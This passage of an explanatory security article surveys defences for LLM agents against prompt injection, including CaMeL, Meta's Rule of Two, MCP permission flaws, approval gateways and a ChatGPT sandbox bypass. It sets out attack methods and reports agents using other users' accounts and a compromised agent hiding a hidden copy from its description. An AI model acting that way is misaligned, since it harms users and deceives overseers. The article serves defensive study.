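| 1 | Fetch the latest email | From outside the firm |
| 2 | Have the quarantined model find the address in it | From outside the firm |
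| 3 | Open the employee's file with the manager's rights | Only the manager and the personnel department may read it |
| 4 | Have the quarantined model find the start date in it | Only the manager and the personnel department may read it |
| 5 | Send the date to the address | The interpreter checks the policy first |

At step 5, the firm's policy might allow the message only if the firm already trusts the address and has cleared the contractor to see start dates. Otherwise, the interpreter blocks the message or asks the manager.

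Now suppose the outsider wrote the email. An instruction in it to send him the whole team's files would have no effect, because the plan has no such step and the quarantined model cannot add one. He could instead trick the quarantined model into returning his own address. Willison's original design would then have sent him the start date, a flaw that CaMeL's designers pointed out. CaMeL's interpreter tracks where the address came from, and it blocks the message because the address came from an email and is not on the firm's list.

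CaMeL treats the manager's request as trusted, so it still depends on the login to establish that the request is hers.

### Security and completed tasks

Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo's simulated workplaces. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded when an adapted version of CaMeL was run on the whole benchmark. However, the adapted version completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks when there was no attack, while two rival systems each completed 59.

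Two other teams ran CaMeL with its policies on and off. Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, used AgentDojo's 21 tasks in Slack, a workplace chat service. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks three times each. The table shows how many tasks CaMeL completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Model | Policies off | Policies on |
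|---|---|---|---|
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.7 | 15 of 21 (71%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack | Claude Opus 4.8 | 16 of 21 (76%) | 6 of 21 (29%) |
| Slack | GPT-5.4 | 17 of 21 (81%) | 5 of 21 (24%) |
| Slack | Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 of 21 (62%) | 4 of 21 (19%) |
| Banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 (67%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |
| Banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 (71%) | 18 of 48 (38%) |

The office example shows why the policies block so much legitimate work. The real contractor's address also came from an email, so the rule that stops the outsider also blocks the manager's honest request unless the firm has already approved the address. Zhou and colleagues' own system had the same problem, completing 14 to 18 of the Slack tasks without policies and 8 to 10 with them. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers who openly accept this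 tradeoff and deliberately design agents that can't take on arbitrary tasks.

These three teams were all presenting rival systems, so they had less reason to get the best out of CaMeL. But Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), who include one of CaMeL's designers, also found in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that it reduced task completion, even with no policies. On professional tasks that several agents shared, the completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. One difficulty is that the privileged model has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing that output, so the researchers first had to document the format of every tool's output. *ToolFence* (2026) reports that CaMeL was also significantly slower than defences that only add a prompt or a filter.

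Garby and colleagues' results suggest that the plan alone stops most attacks. With the policies off, 5 of 622 completed attack runs succeeded, compared with none of 588 with them on. In about two thirds of the combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the plan for the user's task would never include. Leaving the policies off would still be risky, even if it let a firm keep most of the tasks. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would try to change data that the plan already uses, such as the contractor's address, and only a policy can catch that.

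A plan can also let an attacker control the agent. Two of the five successful attacks involved a request to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, so whoever wrote the file could choose what the agent did.

Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. Inserting an outsider's words into longer text could make the interpreter treat them as trusted. The interpreter also labels a value as secret when a secret causes the program to change it, but not when a secret causes the program to leave it unchanged, even though the unchanged value can reveal just as much. An outsider would find the second gap hard to exploit because he doesn't write the plan, but it means CaMeL's labels do not guarantee secrecy.

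They therefore built an interpreter with machine-checked proofs of how labels spread. Before reading any untrusted data, its agent can also decide that a particular step may rely on such data. With GPT-5.2, the agent completed 36 of the 48 banking runs, and across three models it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

### Agents that pass instructions to each other

CaMeL's designers intended it for a single agent, but many products divide the work among several. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL: a coordinator, an agent that read a database and an agent that sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary of all job applicants to Julie on Slack. The database contained a hidden instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

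The first two agents kept to their plans. But the coordinator wrote the summary, including the hidden instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. That agent treated the coordinator as its user, so its privileged model read the instruction as a trusted request and added the email to its plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. Earlier work by He and colleagues found the same kind of relabelling in coding agents that hand tasks to one another.

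The remedy is to send instructions and data separately. The coordinator might tell the messaging agent to send the attached content to the attached recipient, while the content travels in a channel that the privileged model cannot read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains text from a tool.

On a version of AgentDojo with several agents, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent ran CaMeL separately, and zero with the separate channels. Every attack that got past the separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. Success rates differed widely between models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time on GPT-4.1 and never on GPT-5.5, so the benchmark cannot show whether the defenses help GPT-5.5. Even with zero successes in 949 attempts on each model, the true rate could still be as high as 0.4%. On the professional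 tasks, the separate channels reduced completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

### Meta's Rule of Two

A firm can limit the damage from prompt injection without a special interpreter. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until models can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in any session:

- It processes untrusted input.
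- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

In the manager's session, the office assistant has all three properties, because it reads outsiders' emails, opens personnel files and sends replies. The firm could let it read only emails from trusted senders, remove its access to the files while it reads the inbox, or let it send messages only to approved recipients. If a task needs all three, Meta wants human approval of the agent's actions or another reliable check.

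An agent can also change its properties during a session. For example, it could browse the web first and then open internal systems, as long as it permanently loses the ability to communicate when it switches.

Meta reports no tests of the rule and bases it on the argument that an injected instruction must enter the agent, reach something valuable and have an effect, so removing any one of these stages stops the attack. The argument holds only if the firm correctly identifies what is sensitive and every way the agent can communicate.

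Meta's own Instagram recovery assistant had all three properties. The rule's exception would have allowed this design with a reliable check, but the system's check on email addresses failed.

### Permissions that belong to someone else

A check outside the model can work as intended and still apply the wrong person's permissions. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a separate program that holds the login details for a service, such as a database, and carries out agents' requests. The service receives only the server's identity, not that of the agent or person behind a request.

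In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) found three ways these servers handle permissions. Some check nothing. Many get permission once and then reuse it for every later request, whoever sends it. A smaller number tie the permission to a particular caller and require new permission when a different caller appears. If the office assistant's file server worked the second way, the manager could log in during the morning and another program could use her access in the afternoon. The researchers call this caller identity confusion. It is a confused deputy problem that can occur even if the model makes no mistakes.

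The researchers built a program to analyse server code, with live tests for some cases, and ran it on 6,137 MCP servers. It classed 2,846 of them (46.4%) as insecure because permission was missing or one caller could reuse another's. Popular projects had the same problem. In a separate review of 87 projects with more than 1,000 GitHub stars, 8 had flaws that could let an attacker run commands on the server remotely.

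The 46.4% figure is the share of servers with a weakness, whether or not anyone has attacked them. An attacker has to reach the server, which is harder if it runs only on its owner's computer. However, the attacker does not need to steal a password, because the server already has the access they want.

Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* that MCP doesn't require software to verify which provider a tool belongs to. An agent connected to several servers may therefore run a tool from the wrong one.

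### Passwords in an agent's memory

An assistant that serves many people may keep their passwords in a shared memory. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an agent finds another user's password there. They used AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps with 99 users. For each task, they replaced the user's password for one app with another user's valid password, without labeling whose it was.

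Each of the seven models tested used the wrong person's account in 28 to 33 of 35 runs and changed something in that account in 4 to 15 runs. The passwords were genuine, so the apps' login checks accepted them. The checks confirmed whose account it was but could not detect that the agent was working for someone else.

A test that measured only whether the agent finished its task could miss this. Three of the models passed AppWorld's official check in 29 runs where they had used another person's account. In one run, DeepSeek used someone else's saved card to buy the earbuds its user wanted, and it passed all nine tests.

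Because So and colleagues designed this as a stress test, the rates don't show how often the mistake happens in practice. When they let agents search a shared memory of past logins, the search returned another user's password for 84.7% of the apps that a task needed. But no model used another user's password in more than 3 of 60 runs when the notes were in their ordinary form. The risk was greatest when the user's own password was missing and the memory held a single substitute presented as the user's. Putting the user's own password beside the substitute cut misuse from 31 of 35 runs to 1 for DeepSeek and none for Claude Sonnet 5.

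Naming the owner in the note also reduced misuse, from 92 runs to 1 across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the note named the owner. But much of the misuse returned when the note named the wrong owner, so the name must come from a verified login and not from the conversation. Keeping each user's passwords in a separate store was the only measure that removed the exposure entirely, and So et al. recommend naming the owner as a second layer behind that kind of access control.

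### Approving the exact action

CaMeL and the Rule of Two both rely on a person to decide when their rules cannot settle a request. SafeBreach's attacks on Gemini showed how this can fail. A user who said yes to a harmless question appeared to be agreeing to open a window. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) sets two conditions for a useful approval. A compromised agent must be unable to produce it, and it must cover exactly the action that follows. European payment rules similarly require the code that authorises an online payment to be tied to the amount and the payee.

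Their system works as follows:

1. The agent requests an action, and a gateway on a separate computer converts the request into a standard description, D. It includes every detail of the action but none of the agent's explanation.
2. The gateway displays D on the user's phone. If the agent's explanation appears at all, it is in a box marked as untrusted.
3. If the user approves, the phone signs a challenge tied to h = H(D) with a private key. H is a hash function, which turns a description into a short fingerprint that no other description is likely to share.
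4. The gateway carries out the stored action only once, and only if its fingerprint is still h.

In a test by Kodathala and colleagues, a user asked an agent to email a report to her boss. The compromised agent added a hidden copy to the attacker's address and left the copy out of its description of the email. Fifteen language models acted as approvers. All 15 approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the gateway's.

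The models caught 98% of all the attacks in this test when they had the gateway's description, compared with 30% without it. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder in the test materials. No people took part, so the test didn't measure how carefully a busy manager would read the screen.

A compromised agent that sent repeated requests to a simulated human approver still got a harmful one through 45% to 60% of the time. CaMeL's designers acknowledge a similar risk, that people may start to agree to everything if software asks them too often. Using a phone added no measurable protection over a trusted screen on the agent's own computer. A firm could therefore start with the screen, which is cheaper, although it would not help if the agent took over that computer.

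Existing products do less. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents. In four of the eight they could test for changes after approval, an action could be altered between its approval and its execution. None of the seven they could test for repeated requests limited such requests within a run.

### The Lockdown Mode bypass

An outside control also has to cover every route data can leave by. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is an optional setting for people who handle sensitive information. It restricts connections to other services and limits or disables features such as web browsing, so an injected instruction has fewer ways to send data out.

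In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that the security company Check Point had found a way around the sandbox ChatGPT uses to preview web pages. ChatGPT can display a preview when a conversation contains a page's code. The sandbox is a restricted area that keeps the page away from the rest of the application and prompts the user before contacting outside services. ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed pop-ups. Check Point placed one frame inside another to open a pop-up that was free of the sandbox's restrictions. In the worst case, the pop-up appeared without a click.

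Check Point warned that attackers could have used the flaw to steal data or passwords, or to deliver malware. OpenAI fixed it on its own servers, and TechRadar does not mention any victims.

The flaw was in ordinary web code, so training the model to rank instructions better would not have fixed it. Lockdown Mode restricted the routes its designers had considered, but the preview was another route. Similarly, a strict policy on the office assistant's email tool would not protect the personnel files if the assistant could put their contents into a link that the manager's browser opened automatically.

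### How the designs handle delayed triggers

AgentDojo's attacks take effect within a single task, so these results do not measure protection against an instruction triggered later. But the designs indicate what should happen in that case. Suppose the outsider's email contains an instruction to send him a personnel file when the manager next writes "thanks". The assistant summarises the email, and the manager replies "thanks".

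| Control | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The file tool checks only the login | The tool opens the file, because the session really is the manager's |
| CaMeL keeps the summary as labelled data | The privileged model sees only "thanks" and plans no further action |
| The application copies the summary into the privileged model's prompt | The model may plan to send the file, and only a policy can stop it |
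| The firm applies the Rule of Two | The file stays inside if the session still lacks one of the three properties |
| The manager must approve the exact action | Her phone shows the file and the recipient, and "thanks" does not count as approval |

The danger in the third row is realistic, because Gemini copied the planted instruction into its own summary in Rehberger's attack. An application that uses CaMeL would have to preserve the labels on its earlier answers or withhold those answers from the privileged model, even though a user's next request often refers to them.

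CaMeL's policies may also miss an attack that unfolds over time. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes them as "temporally local", meaning they check each tool call as it happens. This makes it harder to express a rule that depends on the order of several events, such as one that bars the assistant from sending anything after it reads outside mail until the manager makes a new request.

The Rule of Two has a similar weakness because it applies to one session at a time. If an outsider's email gets a false fact or an instruction into the assistant's long-term memory, a new session may seem to contain no untrusted input even though it does. The firm would have to treat the memory as untrusted too, or record the source of everything in it.

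Controls outside the model help more against a backdoor in the model's weights. An outsider cannot activate a backdoor in CaMeL's privileged model by emailing the trigger phrase, because that model never reads the email. If an employee types the phrase, the file tool still checks her access rights. Garby and colleagues prove that, with their interpreter, even a fully compromised model cannot exceed what the tools' policies allow unless its plan marks untrusted data as acceptable.

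### What outside checks cannot stop

These controls act when a model requests an action, so they have little effect on an answer in plain text. A model can give instructions for making a weapon from knowledge it already contains, without using a file or tool. The quarantined model can also give the manager a false summary of an email without breaking any policy. Meta lists misinformation in an agent's answers among the problems its rule does not address.

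Permission checks can allow a harmful action when the user has asked the agent to rely on an untrusted source. In both attacks that succeeded against Garby and colleagues' agent, the user asked it to read a text file and make the payment described there. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with his own payment request, and the agent paid him. The labels correctly showed that the payment details came from an untrusted file, but the user had told the agent to use that file. Blocking every such payment would have stopped the attacks, but it would also have blocked legitimate bills. CaMeL's designers had encountered the same case and excluded it from the attacks they aimed to stop.

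Authorised people can also misuse their own access. If the manager decides to sell her team's home addresses, her login is genuine, she made the request herself, and the file tool correctly opens the files. A policy could limit how many files she opens in a day or where she sends them, but it cannot determine why she wants them. Kodathala and colleagues say their system is not meant to stop a person who knowingly approves a harmful action. It would still leave the firm with a signed record showing that the approval to send those addresses to that buyer came from her phone.
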